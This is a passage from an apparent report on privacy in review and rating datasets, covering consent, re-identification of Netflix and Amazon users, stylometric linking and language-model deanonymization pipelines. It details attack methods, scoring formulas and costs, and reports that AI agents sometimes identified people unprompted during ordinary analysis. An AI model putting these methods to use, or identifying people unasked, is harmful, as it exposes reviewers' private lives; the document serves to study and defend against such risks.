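- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information

Crawling involves no interaction with reviewers, so the question for a review dataset is whether its information is both "identifiable" and "private". Information is private if it concerns behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It is also private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

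A public Amazon review usually doesn't count as private because its author meant to publish it. If the file has codes in place of names, a researcher may also conclude that the review isn't identifiable. Either conclusion is enough to take the work outside the rule. Netflix subscribers had given their ratings to the company and could expect them to stay there, so those ratings were private. Whether the rule applied to them therefore depended entirely on whether a researcher could readily identify the subscribers. That seemed much less likely in 2006 than it did after two researchers had identified some of them.

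Research that involves human subjects can still be exempt. One exemption covers the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available. Another covers information that researchers record in a form that does not readily reveal who the people are, as long as they don't contact or try to re-identify them. A benchmark made of public reviews therefore often gets no ethics review, even when its file includes display names.

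The test is weak for data of this kind because it asks what the researcher could readily find out, while a published dataset also reaches people with other skills, information and motives. Under the rule, a board that does review a study should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If a study of purchases leads to software that detects pregnancy in strangers, the board would not consider the harm to those strangers. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?*, criticised the exemptions for assuming that public data pose little risk. They argued that much of the danger comes from how people later use a dataset and what they combine it with.

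A single board review before release would make more sense than a review of each of the hundreds of papers that use the same Amazon file. It would take less work and be more useful, because someone could still remove a field or shorten the histories. Federal agencies could also change which datasets qualify, since the current version of the rule requires them to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

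### How papers and catalogues handle consent

When authors do discuss the matter, they often have to rely on whoever released the data. In *Recommendations by Concise User Profiles from Review Text*, Torbati, Tigunova and colleagues (2023) built short profiles of readers from their Amazon and Goodreads reviews. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that the reviewers' privacy could be a concern, but say that, to the best of their knowledge, the datasets were "already sanitized and anonymized for public research". They add that both sites prohibit hate speech and other offensive content, which has no bearing on consent.

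The authors were probably sincere in their belief about the data, but they had reasons to doubt it. Their Amazon reviews came from the collection whose documentation lists a field for the reviewer's name. Their method tries to leave out personal background in reviews, which it treats as noise, so they knew that the text contained personal details. Some of these details remained after filtering, and one sample profile in the paper includes sentences about the reviewer's family copied from real reviews.

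Torbati and colleagues made the problem worse by selecting the 1,000 users from each site who wrote the longest reviews on average, since these users are likely to be among those who disclosed the most. The paper presents readable profiles as an advantage because users could inspect and correct them, but the 2,000 people in the experiment had no chance to do so.

A European research catalogue takes a similar position in its entry for McAuley's 2014 Amazon collection, *Amazon reviews* (Trasarti, 2018). The entry has "No" in the fields for consent of the data subject, personal data, and whether people had manifestly made their personal data public. The licence is "Not specified", although another field limits use to non-commercial research.

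These answers may be less of an admission than they seem, because questions about consent and publicity don't arise if a dataset contains no personal data, and "No" may simply be the form's default. But this explanation depends on the claim that there are no personal data, and the 2014 files include display names. The third answer is also hard to reconcile with defending the dataset on the grounds that the reviews were already public. Under European law, consent is one of several possible grounds for using personal data, so its absence alone would not make the collection unlawful.

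### What people expect when researchers study their posts

The best-known surveys are about Twitter. *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018) surveyed 268 users. Roughly six in ten had not known that researchers used public tweets, and nearly two thirds thought researchers should need permission to do so. People were more comfortable if their tweet was one of millions in a study, and less comfortable if they had since deleted it. Both conditions apply to the Amazon datasets, which are enormous but can keep reviews that reviewers have deleted.

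*Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (Williams, Burnap and Sloan, 2017) reports a survey of 564 British Twitter users. Most had little or no concern about universities using their posts, while about half were concerned about commercial use. Yet around four in five expected researchers to ask before publishing their tweets, and about nine in ten wanted to be anonymous in anything published. People can therefore accept analysis of their posts and still object to publication. A benchmark involves both, because anyone who downloads it gets the full text of each review.

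These figures apply only roughly to reviews. Neither study sampled Twitter users at random or asked about reviews. Reviewers may mind research use less because they write for strangers, whereas many people tweet mainly for their followers. But reviewers may also mind more, because a review can come with proof that its author bought a particular medicine, and a tweet normally doesn't.

Research on shoppers themselves is mostly about how companies use shoppers' data. In a 2014 experiment with 385 people, Zhang, Wang and Jin, in *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems*, described versions of Amazon's recommender that used either product ratings or purchase history, with or without user control over the data. Having control made people less worried about the use of their purchase history, but not about the use of their ratings. A verified review contains both a rating and a record of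 purchase, so it is unclear which result applies.

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of Chinese platforms that sell local services, such as restaurant meals. The practitioners described their efforts to protect privacy, but the users considered those efforts insufficient. These users got recommendations in return for their data, whereas reviewers in a crawled dataset get nothing directly. That might make reviewers less willing to have their data used, though some might trust a university more than a shop.

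A better survey would recruit Amazon reviewers and show them what a benchmark contains: all their reviews in order, under one code, with times and purchase flags. If it asked only whether researchers may read public reviews, more people would probably agree, but they would be agreeing to much less than the datasets publish.

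## Identifying people from ratings and purchases alone

The colleague recognised the camping shopper's history from a rough memory of two purchases, without a name or review text. Researchers call what an attacker knows from elsewhere "auxiliary information", and it may be as ordinary as a few films the target has discussed in public.

Frankowski, Cosley and colleagues (2006), in *You are what you say*, tried this kind of matching on MovieLens, a site where members discussed films in a public forum but their ratings were kept private. The researchers used the films each forum user had mentioned to search for that person in the private ratings. They could identify a large proportion of the forum's users.

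The researchers then looked for defences. They considered it impractical for MovieLens to prevent the matches by hiding ratings, because it would have had to change too much of its data. Forum users couldn't protect themselves by leaving some of the films they had rated out of their posts. Mentioning a few popular films they had never rated worked much better, because it sent the search towards the wrong people.

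That trick would probably work less well against the method that *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) used on the Netflix Prize data. The method tolerates some false items and gives popular films little weight. It also needs only two to eight ratings per person, whereas Frankowski and colleagues had used an average of 29.

### Why few histories look alike

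Both attacks depend on sparsity. Each person rates or buys only a tiny share of all items, so few histories resemble one another. The average subscriber in the Netflix file rated 209 of 17,770 films, or just over 1%. Amazon sells millions of products, so its reviewers each review a far smaller share.

Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the similarity of two histories by dividing the number of items they share by the number that appear in either one. Two viewers who have each rated 100 films, with 20 in common, have a similarity of 20/180, or 0.11. They would need 67 films in common to score above 0.5. The vast majority of Netflix subscribers had no one else in the file with a similarity to them above 0.5, even when the researchers ignored stars and dates and compared only which films people had rated.

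Each known item therefore rules out many people. One way to measure this is in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits. A film that only 50 subscribers rated supplies 13 bits, while one that 200,000 rated supplies just over one. The bits from different films don't fully add up, because people who like one obscure horror film often like others, but a handful of items can still be enough to identify someone's record.

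Older research on re-identification focused on demographic details. Schneier on Security's *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset* (2007) cites an estimate that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth uniquely identifies 87% of Americans. A publisher can make a short list of fields like these less precise until several people share every combination, a standard called k-anonymity. A viewing history has no such short list, because an attacker might know that the person watched any one of the films in it.

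### How the Netflix method picks a record

The method gives every record in the file a score for how well it fits the auxiliary information. In its basic form, the score is

score = Σ sᵢ / log(nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of people who rated film *i*, and sᵢ is 1 if the record contains that film with a similar rating and date, and 0 if it doesn't. A rare film counts for more because fewer people could match it by chance. With natural logarithms, a film with 50 raters has a weight of 1/3.91 = 0.26, and a film with 200,000 raters has a weight of 1/12.2 = 0.08, so the rare film counts about three times as much.

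Suppose an attacker knows three films that a colleague has rated, and two records in the file fit best.

| Film | Raters | Weight | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure documentary | 50 | 0.26 | Match | No match |
| Older thriller | 2,000 | 0.13 | Match | Match |
| Blockbuster | 200,000 | 0.08 | Match | Match |
| Score | | | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Record A has the higher score, but some record will always come first, even if the colleague isn't in the file. The method therefore accepts the best match only if it stands clear of the second best:

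(best score − second-best score) / σ ≥ 1.5,

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the file. If σ is 0.04 in this example, the gap is more than six standard deviations, and the method accepts record A. If the attacker had known only the thriller and the blockbuster, the two records would have tied and the method would have reported no match.

Requiring a larger gap usually raises precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct. It also lowers recall, the share of all true matches that the method finds.

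For the Netflix test, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave partial credit for ratings and dates that were close, using scales of 1.5 stars and 30 days. They chose the values that gave the best results on this dataset. They point out that a real attacker would tune the method in the same way, so this is less of a weakness here than it would be in many experiments.

### How many items an attacker needs at worst

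The researchers also proved how many known items are enough in a very unfavourable case. The proof uses a simpler method, in which a record has to fit every known item to remain a candidate. The number of items is

m ≥ (log N − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ)).

Here N is the number of records, ε is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts, and δ sets how different a record must be from the target's to count as a false match. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a false match is any record with a similarity of 0.49 or less.

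The proof uses the fact that a false match fits a randomly chosen item from the target's history less than half the time. The chance that it fits *m* such items is therefore below (1/2)ᵐ, and the chance that any false match among the N records fits them all is below N × (1/2)ᵐ. For the 480,189 Netflix records, this bound is 0.014 with 25 items and 0.007 with 26. The attacker wanted a risk of at most 0.01, so 26 items are enough.

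By itself, this guarantees only a record whose similarity to the target's is above 0.49. That record might belong to someone with similar tastes, although the attacker could still learn a good deal about the target from it. If the data are so sparse that no other person's record is that similar, the record must be the target's own.

An attacker usually needs far fewer than 26 items because the data is sparse. The proof allows for every stranger in the file fitting almost half of the target's items, but most strangers fit hardly any. If a stranger had a 1 in 100 chance of fitting each item, four items would be enough, since the expected number of strangers fitting all four would be 480,189 × (1/100)⁴, or about 0.005.

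A bigger dataset offers little protection. Amazon Reviews 2023 covers 54.5 million people, more than a hundred times as many as the Netflix file, but the same formula gives 33 items instead of 26. Most Amazon reviewers have written fewer than 33 reviews, so their risk depends on how unusual the few products they reviewed are.

### What the Netflix tests found

In the main experiment, Narayanan and Shmatikov picked records from the file at random. They gave the method a few ratings from each, with added errors, and checked whether it found the right record.

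| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, up to two of them wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, up to two of them wrong, with no dates | 84% |
| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |

The condition about less popular films is easy to meet, because 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500. Even when two dated ratings did not identify the target's record, the attacker lacked only about 3 bits of information, which is like having to choose among eight equally likely records. Knowing roughly how many films the target had rated could more than double the chance of success in some cases, even if the number was off by half.

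The experiment measured how easily an attacker could find a subscriber's record after learning the right things about that subscriber. The researchers took their clues from the Netflix file itself and didn't measure how many subscribers had told anyone about eight films, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could name 99% of Netflix's subscribers.

They got closer to a real attack by using the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films in public, often under their own names. IMDb's terms restricted crawling, so the researchers tested only about 50 of its users. Two of them strongly matched Netflix records. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the next for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the rest, the gap was no more than 2.

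Those two matches are probably right, because such large gaps are very unlikely to arise by chance. But nobody confirmed them with the people concerned, so the test doesn't measure precision. It doesn't measure recall either, because the researchers didn't know how many of the 50 were in the Netflix file. A gap of 2 would pass the method's usual cut-off of 1.5, so in practice the researchers relied on a much stricter standard than in their main experiment.

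Another release from 2006 did lead to a confirmed identification. AOL, an internet company, published its users' searches with numbers in place of names. Reporters traced one woman from her searches, and she confirmed they were hers.

The IMDb test also shows what an attacker could learn. One of the matched Netflix records included ratings of films about politics and religion and of films with gay themes, none of which the person had rated on IMDb. In an earlier draft, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov used ratings like these to guess the person's politics, religion and body size. In the published version, they warn against drawing conclusions from film preferences alone. A wrong match would do a different harm by attaching a stranger's viewing history to someone's name.

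### Netflix's defence and the reply

Netflix had said on its contest website that people probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, even if they knew all their own ratings and dates. It explained that the file contained less than a tenth of the company's data and that it had perturbed the file by altering some of the entries.

Narayanan and Shmatikov checked how much Netflix had altered the ratings by asking some acquaintances for their rating histories, and found two of these people in the published file. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other, and some of those differences may be there because the subscribers later changed their own ratings. Two people are too few to show how much Netflix altered the whole file, and the researchers couldn't tell how many dates it had changed. But their method can identify a subscriber from eight ratings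 even if two are wrong, so errors in around 2% of ratings would hardly hinder it.

For these two matches, the researchers knew whose histories they were looking for and started with hundreds of ratings for each person. The matches show that people could find themselves in the file, which Netflix had said was unlikely, but not that an attacker with only a few clues could find them.

The argument that sampling protects people is partly right. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005 and published the records of roughly one in eight, so most were not exposed. Sampling also creates a risk of false matches, because the target may be missing from the sample while someone similar is in it. The researchers tested this by removing each target's record and running the method again. With high probability, it correctly reported no match, provided that the attacker knew enough about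 the target.

The sample doesn't seem to have been random either. It contained surprisingly few people with short histories, and the researchers suspected that Netflix had chosen mainly from subscribers with more than 20 ratings. Longer histories are more useful for testing recommenders, but they also make people easier to identify. Current benchmarks that discard short histories select people in much the same way.

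Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after some of its subscribers sued, but the data from the first had already been public for years. Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that the damage could continue for anyone already identified in it. If such a person opened an account elsewhere under a new pseudonym and discussed the same films, someone could use the Netflix record to trace the new account back to them.

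### Card purchases and the argument about uniqueness

Purchases can single people out as easily as film ratings can. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one country. For 90% of people, the shops and dates of four randomly chosen purchases were enough to distinguish them from everyone else in the data. Adding the approximate price of each purchase raised the share of people who could be singled out by 22% on average.

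They also made the data vaguer by replacing each exact day with a 15-day period, each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops, and each price with a broad range. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. An attacker would therefore need to collect more information, which may be difficult for a colleague but hardly for a company that records everything its customers do.

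The risk also varied between groups. Four purchases singled out 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes and 88% of those with low incomes. The groups differed most in how they divided their shopping among shops, which may explain the gaps. An average can therefore understate the risk for people with varied or unusual habits.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected that these figures overstate the danger. Their best argument is that the 1.1 million people were probably only a fraction of the country's population, so a person who is unique in the sample may not be unique in the population. Suppose two people in the country made the same four purchases, and only one of them is in the file. An attacker looking for the other will find a single match to the wrong person.

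This objection is strong unless the attacker already knows that the target is in the file, for example because the target mentioned banking with the company that released it. In that case, a unique match must be the target's record. De Montjoye and colleagues counted exact matches and had no rule for rejecting doubtful ones, like the 1.5-standard-deviation threshold used in the Netflix attack.

Sánchez and colleagues also rightly point out that a unique record still has no name on it, so an attacker has to link it to a source that names the person. The 90% figure therefore measures how many people are at risk, not how many have been identified. The card study did not test any link to outside records.

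Their other claim, that proper anonymisation solves the problem, is less convincing for recommender data. They criticised de Montjoye and colleagues for blurring shops, dates and prices separately, which can leave only one person with a particular combination of the three, and they showed that grouping similar records worked better. But they tested this on synthetic hospital records, which have a short, fixed set of fields. A shopper's history can include any of millions of products, so it is much harder to find several people who match on everything an attacker might know.

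### Linking one set of reviews to another

Amazon's reviews can be the target of an attack or the auxiliary information used in one. Schneier on Security suggested in 2007 that Amazon's book reviews might help someone put names to an anonymous file of card purchases or to a larger set of book reviews. The Netflix data is another obvious target. Its ratings date from December 1999 to December 2005, and McAuley's 2014 Amazon collection, which has film reviews with display names, covers that whole period.

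In principle, someone could use an Amazon customer's film reviews in place of the IMDb ratings. A correct match would connect the person's Netflix ratings to a display name and to everything else the person reviewed on Amazon, a combination that neither company would have published. The attacker would not need to crawl a website, because researchers have already collected both files.

Many attempts would probably fail, though. Netflix published ratings from only about an eighth of its subscribers, and most Amazon customers review few films, so few people may appear in both files with enough films in common. Somebody might rate a film on Netflix the night they watched it and review the DVD on Amazon a year later. A household might also share a Netflix account. Even a very strong match would need confirmation from the person or one of the companies, as the IMDb matches did.

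In some ways, newer Amazon data is more useful to an attacker than card records. A card payment shows which shop someone went to on a certain day, while a review identifies one product out of millions. The 2023 release also includes exact posting times, which could help a company that has its own log of what people did online and when, though not a friend who remembers only that someone bought a pram last spring.

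However, an attacker who knows about a purchase may not know whether the person reviewed it. If the attacker knows about ten purchases and the shopper reviewed only two of them, eight of the ten clues are useless. The 99% figure from Netflix can't be applied to Amazon reviewers, because that test allowed at most two wrong clues out of eight.

### Who would hold the matching information

Companies hold the most data that could be used to identify people. Schneier on Security mentions search engines, shops with detailed purchase records, and data brokers, which collect and sell personal data from many sources. A card issuer or a large shop could probably match a large number of people to a purchase dataset if it tried.

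Companies seldom need to identify people from ratings and purchases alone. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets: a decade later*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) describe a booming market for linking different companies' records about the same people. Most of this linking relies on scrambled email addresses and phone numbers. If two companies scramble the same address with the same formula, they get the same code and can use it to join their records. A company that can do this has little reason to search for people in an old research dataset, unless the dataset contains information it can't buy.

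People who know the target personally have much less data, but they may have a stronger motive. Narayanan and Shmatikov give the example of a boss who looks up an employee's viewing history after a casual conversation. Friends could identify someone's record even more easily, because Netflix then let subscribers see their friends' ratings. Partners and relatives often know what someone bought, roughly when, and why.

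The former husband of user 5520, the invented Amazon reviewer from earlier, might remember the Polish–English picture book and the adult bed rail. If 40 people reviewed the book and only one of them also reviewed a bed rail, that person is probably her. He can check the match against the running shoes he gave her, and then see that she later reviewed a guide to divorce. He can do this without a special algorithm if he is able to search a large file.

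An acquaintance may also know things about a person that aren't in her purchases. MovieLens-1M, for example, lists each person's gender, age band, occupation and ZIP code, and an acquaintance usually knows all four. The first three alone allow 294 combinations, and the file covers only 6,040 people, so adding the ZIP code would often leave a single candidate even without using any film ratings.

An acquaintance usually can't tell in advance whether the target is in the dataset. This is less of an obstacle with the largest releases, because someone who has seen a friend's review on Amazon has good reason to expect it in a crawl of Amazon reviews. A stranger who finds a few public reviews under a real name could also use the products and dates to find the same person's code in the 2023 release, which has no display names.

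Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that whoever holds the data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals, rather than critics having to show that someone can. This is a demanding standard for a university laboratory, which can't know what every former partner, employer or data broker knows about the people in the data. The standard is easier to defend for a file that anyone can download, because the publisher can choose what to include, while the people in the file usually don't know it exists.

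## Identifying people from the text of their reviews

User 5520's former husband could find her in a dataset because he remembered some of her purchases. Her reviews could also identify her to people who know nothing about her shopping, either through her writing style, such as her favourite words, sentence length and use of exclamation marks, or through details she discloses, such as her father's stroke. Replacing her name with a code doesn't remove this risk, because the style and details remain in the review text.

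Identifying a reviewer by writing style requires other writing by the same person, but the two texts don't need to share any facts. Facts disclosed in a review can identify someone who has published nothing else if another source, such as an employer's staff page or a local newspaper, records the same facts.

A person's usual subjects can also identify them. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a language model the titles and abstracts of scientific papers, with five possible authors for each. The model put the right author first 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It kept the true author on its shortlist in 84% of cases when the other candidates worked in unrelated fields, but only about 52% to 62% when they worked on similar problems. Topic therefore mattered a great deal, though the model may also have used the authors' wording.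 Researchers who tried the same task were right only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the study is a poor guide to how models compare with people.

### Recognising Yelp reviewers by their letters

For an early test published in 2011 and 2012, *Exploring Linkability of User Reviews*, Almishari and Tsudik collected 1,076,850 Yelp reviews by 1,997 people. They shuffled each person's reviews, set aside up to 60 as if they were anonymous, and left the rest under the person's account. A program then had to match each anonymous set to the right account using very simple clues.

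The program ignored whole words and counted letters and pairs of adjacent letters. In its main version, it gave every account the score

score = Σ nₚ log P(p | account),

where nₚ is the number of times the letter pair *p* appears in the anonymous reviews, and P(p | account) is that pair's share of all the letter pairs in the account's own reviews. The account with the highest score was the program's answer.

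Small differences in habit add up under this formula. Suppose "ly" makes up 3% of the letter pairs in one person's reviews and 2% in another's, and the two people differ in no other way. If the anonymous text has 1,000 pairs, roughly what two reviews contain, and 30 of them are "ly", the text is about nine times as likely under the first person's habits as under the second's.

Using letter pairs alone, Almishari and Tsudik matched a single anonymous review to the right account for 12% of people. The success rate was 63% with five reviews, 88% with ten and 97% with twenty. When they adjusted the formula and added star ratings, business categories and review length, it rose to 68% for five reviews and 92% for ten. Single letters worked less well, but still identified 83% of people from 60 reviews. *Exploring Linkablility of Community Reviewing* (2011), the first version of the study, reports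 that this surprised the researchers, who had expected letter frequencies to be much the same for everyone writing in English and had planned to use them only as a baseline.

The method probably picks up topics as well as style, because someone who mostly reviews sushi bars will type "su" unusually often. The study did not separate the two.

The study also involved exceptionally active reviewers. Each had written at least 330 reviews, so the program usually had hundreds of known reviews to learn from. With only 20 known and 20 anonymous reviews per person, the program matched about half the people. This rose to about 70% when it matched everyone at once, assuming that each anonymous set belonged to a different account. A later study of reviews, *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014), reached 90% with about 95 known reviews and five anonymous ones. The average person in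 Amazon Reviews 2023 has written about ten reviews in total.

### Amazon reviewers and accounts on other sites

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) also tested author matching on Amazon data in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They selected 135,000 people with at least 100 reviews each from the 2018 collection. They used 100,000 of them to train a neural network that turns a set of reviews into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training moved sets by the same author closer together and sets by different authors farther apart.

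For the test, they split each of the remaining 35,000 people's reviews into an earlier and a later half and used the earlier half to search for the later one. The right author was among the top eight results 82.5% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for eight random picks. A simpler method that compared only word frequencies, which mostly reflect topic, reached 31.6%. Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Insights*, later raised the result to 84.7%, or 89% when they added Reddit comments to the training data.

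In the Amazon dataset, a code already links each person's reviews, so an attacker doesn't need this method to gather them. A possible remedy is to give each person a different code in every product category, but software might still link their reviews by the text. It would probably do worse than in the test, since someone's reviews of vitamins and novels are likely to share fewer words than the earlier and later halves of everything they wrote.

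Neither Amazon study linked reviewers to accounts on another site, but *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (Tweeter, Yelper and Flickerer, 2015; the names are evidently invented) linked Yelp reviewers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers knew which accounts belonged together because each pair shared an email address. From a person's Yelp reviews, their program picked the right Twitter account out of 10,000 for 77% of people, but out of 100,000 for only 18%. The test covered 153 people. The researchers started with 1,889 pairs but dropped 92% of them because the accounts had fewer than 1,000 words of text or were not in English.

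### Four stages of a language-model search

Language models can also use the facts in a text, without needing a structured table of films or letter counts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system with four stages. The table shows how the stages might work on user 5520.

| Stage | What the system does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
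| Extract | A language model reads everything under one account and summarises the details that could identify its owner | Runner, baby born around September, family may speak Polish, ties to a small town, father had a stroke |
| Search | Software turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the most similar accounts elsewhere | A shortlist of 100 people, many of them parents or runners |
| Reason | A language model picks the best candidate or none, and in some tests a stronger model checks the choice | It passes over a runner from the right town whose children are teenagers |
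| Calibrate | The system estimates how likely each match is and discards those below a cut-off | It names someone only if the match is strong enough |

The last stage controls the balance between precision and recall. Suppose 200 reviewers also have a profile on another site. The system names 50 of them and gets 45 right, so its precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its recall is 45/200, or 22.5%. With a stricter cut-off, it might name only 10 and get them all right. Precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 5%.

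Lermen and colleagues mainly report recall at a fixed precision. At 99% precision, one in every hundred identifications the system makes is wrong. They compared their system with Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method, which they adapted to each task.

| Test | People to find | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles | 987 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
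| Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% |

Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers, and LinkedIn is a professional network where people use their real names. For each LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It made about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. The older method found one person, partly because it was designed for ratings and had to use a fixed list of 332 job-related attributes. But the system's search stage alone reached only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having language models compare the candidates.

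### Why film fans were harder to find

The film test is the closest to product reviews because it uses people's opinions of particular items. The researchers took Reddit users who had posted in the largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the largest community and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts. The system's only information was which films people had discussed, when they had discussed them and what they thought of them.

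Success depended heavily on how many films appeared in both accounts. At 99% precision, the system identified 1.2% of people with one film in common and 17% of those with ten or more. At 90% precision, these figures rose to 3.1% and 48.1%. Nearly half the people had only one film in common, which kept the overall result low.

Product reviewers could be easier or harder to identify than the people in the film test. The test left out personal facts, while real reviewers mention their children, illnesses and home towns. But the researchers kept only people who had discussed at least one film in both places, and someone who reviews a bed rail on Amazon may never mention it anywhere else. The overall figure of 2.8% is therefore neither a maximum nor a good estimate for reviews. The 45.1% is probably too high for most shoppers, because a career history identifies a person much better than opinions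 about products do.

### What the tests made easier

The LinkedIn test used people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, but these people had not been trying to hide and had probably written more freely than someone who was. The Reddit tests avoided this problem by splitting single accounts, but two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

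Identification also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested the system at anything close to that scale.

A more serious limitation is that everyone in the main tests had a match to find. Suppose a system finds 45% of true matches but also names the wrong person for 0.5% of those who have no match. If only 100 of 10,000 reviewers have a profile on the other site, the system correctly identifies 45 of them and wrongly names about 50 of the other 9,900. More than half of its answers are wrong, though its precision would be about 99% if everyone had a match.

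Lermen and colleagues tried to address this by adding 5,000 Reddit users with no match. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision. This figure is much less certain than it looks. With matches that rare, one false match among the 5,000 added users would have pushed precision far below 90%, so the cut-off behind this result must have produced none. But finding no false matches among 5,000 users is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, a search of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom had a match, would identify 90 correctly and about 6,000 wrongly.

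Lermen and colleagues ran one small test on people who had not revealed who they were. They used a web-searching version of their system on 33 of 125 partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists discussed their use of AI. The system named 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they couldn't be certain. Scientists who describe their own research reveal more about themselves than most shoppers do.

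### When looking someone up becomes cheap

Much of what people write online is public but hard to connect to them, because somebody would have to spend hours reading and cross-checking it. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that it no longer holds. For it to fail, language models only need to do a skilled investigator's work at a price that makes it worth trying on ordinary people.

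When the researchers tried the web-searching system on 338 Hacker News users whose profiles they had stripped of direct identifiers, it correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. At that price, trying to identify all 54.5 million people in Amazon Reviews 2023 would cost about $55 million to $218 million. Someone could instead search the file for people who had reviewed a guide to divorce and try to identify a thousand of them for $1,000 to $4,000, or look for one employee or former partner for a few dollars.

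Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, make a similar argument using older data, including the AOL searches from 2006. They chose 40 search histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers picked promising cases, so this result doesn't give a success rate for AOL users in general, but it shows that a dataset can become riskier long after its release.

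They also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In 20 constructed cases where the task was ordinary analysis, one agent linked the records to the right person 16 times. A researcher who gives an agent a review dataset along with other information about possible reviewers could therefore learn reviewers' names by accident.

Even when searching is easy, someone who has only written "works fine" under three phone chargers is hard to identify, because the reviews contain so little information about them. People who write long, personal reviews are most at risk, and researchers sometimes select them on purpose, as Torbati and colleagues did.

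### Newer models and the missing test

The main tests by Lermen and colleagues used models from late 2025, and models have improved since. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could often name an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The model identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous, never-published peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

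These results depend on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Academics who review for conferences have usually published papers under their own names, while most shoppers have published very little. The risk is greater for a shopper who also writes a blog or often posts on Reddit.

Other models seem to be less capable. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that open-source language models did poorly when given only a list of possible authors. They did better with samples or descriptions of each author's writing, but embeddings of writing style still worked better. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which an open model was about 85% accurate on texts from IMDb and blogs when choosing among only ten authors.

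No published study appears to have given shopping reviews to a current language model and checked whether it could identify the people who wrote them. The Amazon studies matched reviews with other reviews, and the test across Yelp and Twitter is more than ten years old. Researchers could run this test with volunteers who share their own reviews and agree to let a system try to identify them. They should include many people with only a few reviews, and many with no public profile, so that the test also measures how often the system names the wrong person.

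### Defences

Most defences deal with only part of the problem. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* reports that reviews became much harder to link after strangers rewrote them or software translated them into other languages and back. In a newer method, *I Am No One* (2026), a language model describes an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation so that software can paraphrase the text less recognisably. But a paraphrase that keeps the father's stroke and the small town still discloses them, and deleting those facts doesn't change the writing style.

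Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit automated copying and bulk downloads, but a public benchmark is already offered as a bulk download. AI companies could also refuse or monitor requests to identify people. The researchers doubt that this would work well, because summarising a profile, searching for similar ones and ranking the results all look like ordinary tasks.

Almishari and Tsudik proposed that review sites show people how easily their latest reviews could be linked to their earlier ones. This could help people decide what to write next, but it would not help those whose reviews are already in a published dataset, where the text stays the same while the models that can analyze it improve.

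## Recovering user records from trained models

A language model can identify a reviewer from records that someone gives it, but it can also store parts of a dataset in its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Developers train language models on large collections of web pages and files, which may include copies of popular benchmarks. If the same row appears many times in the training data, the model may later reproduce it.

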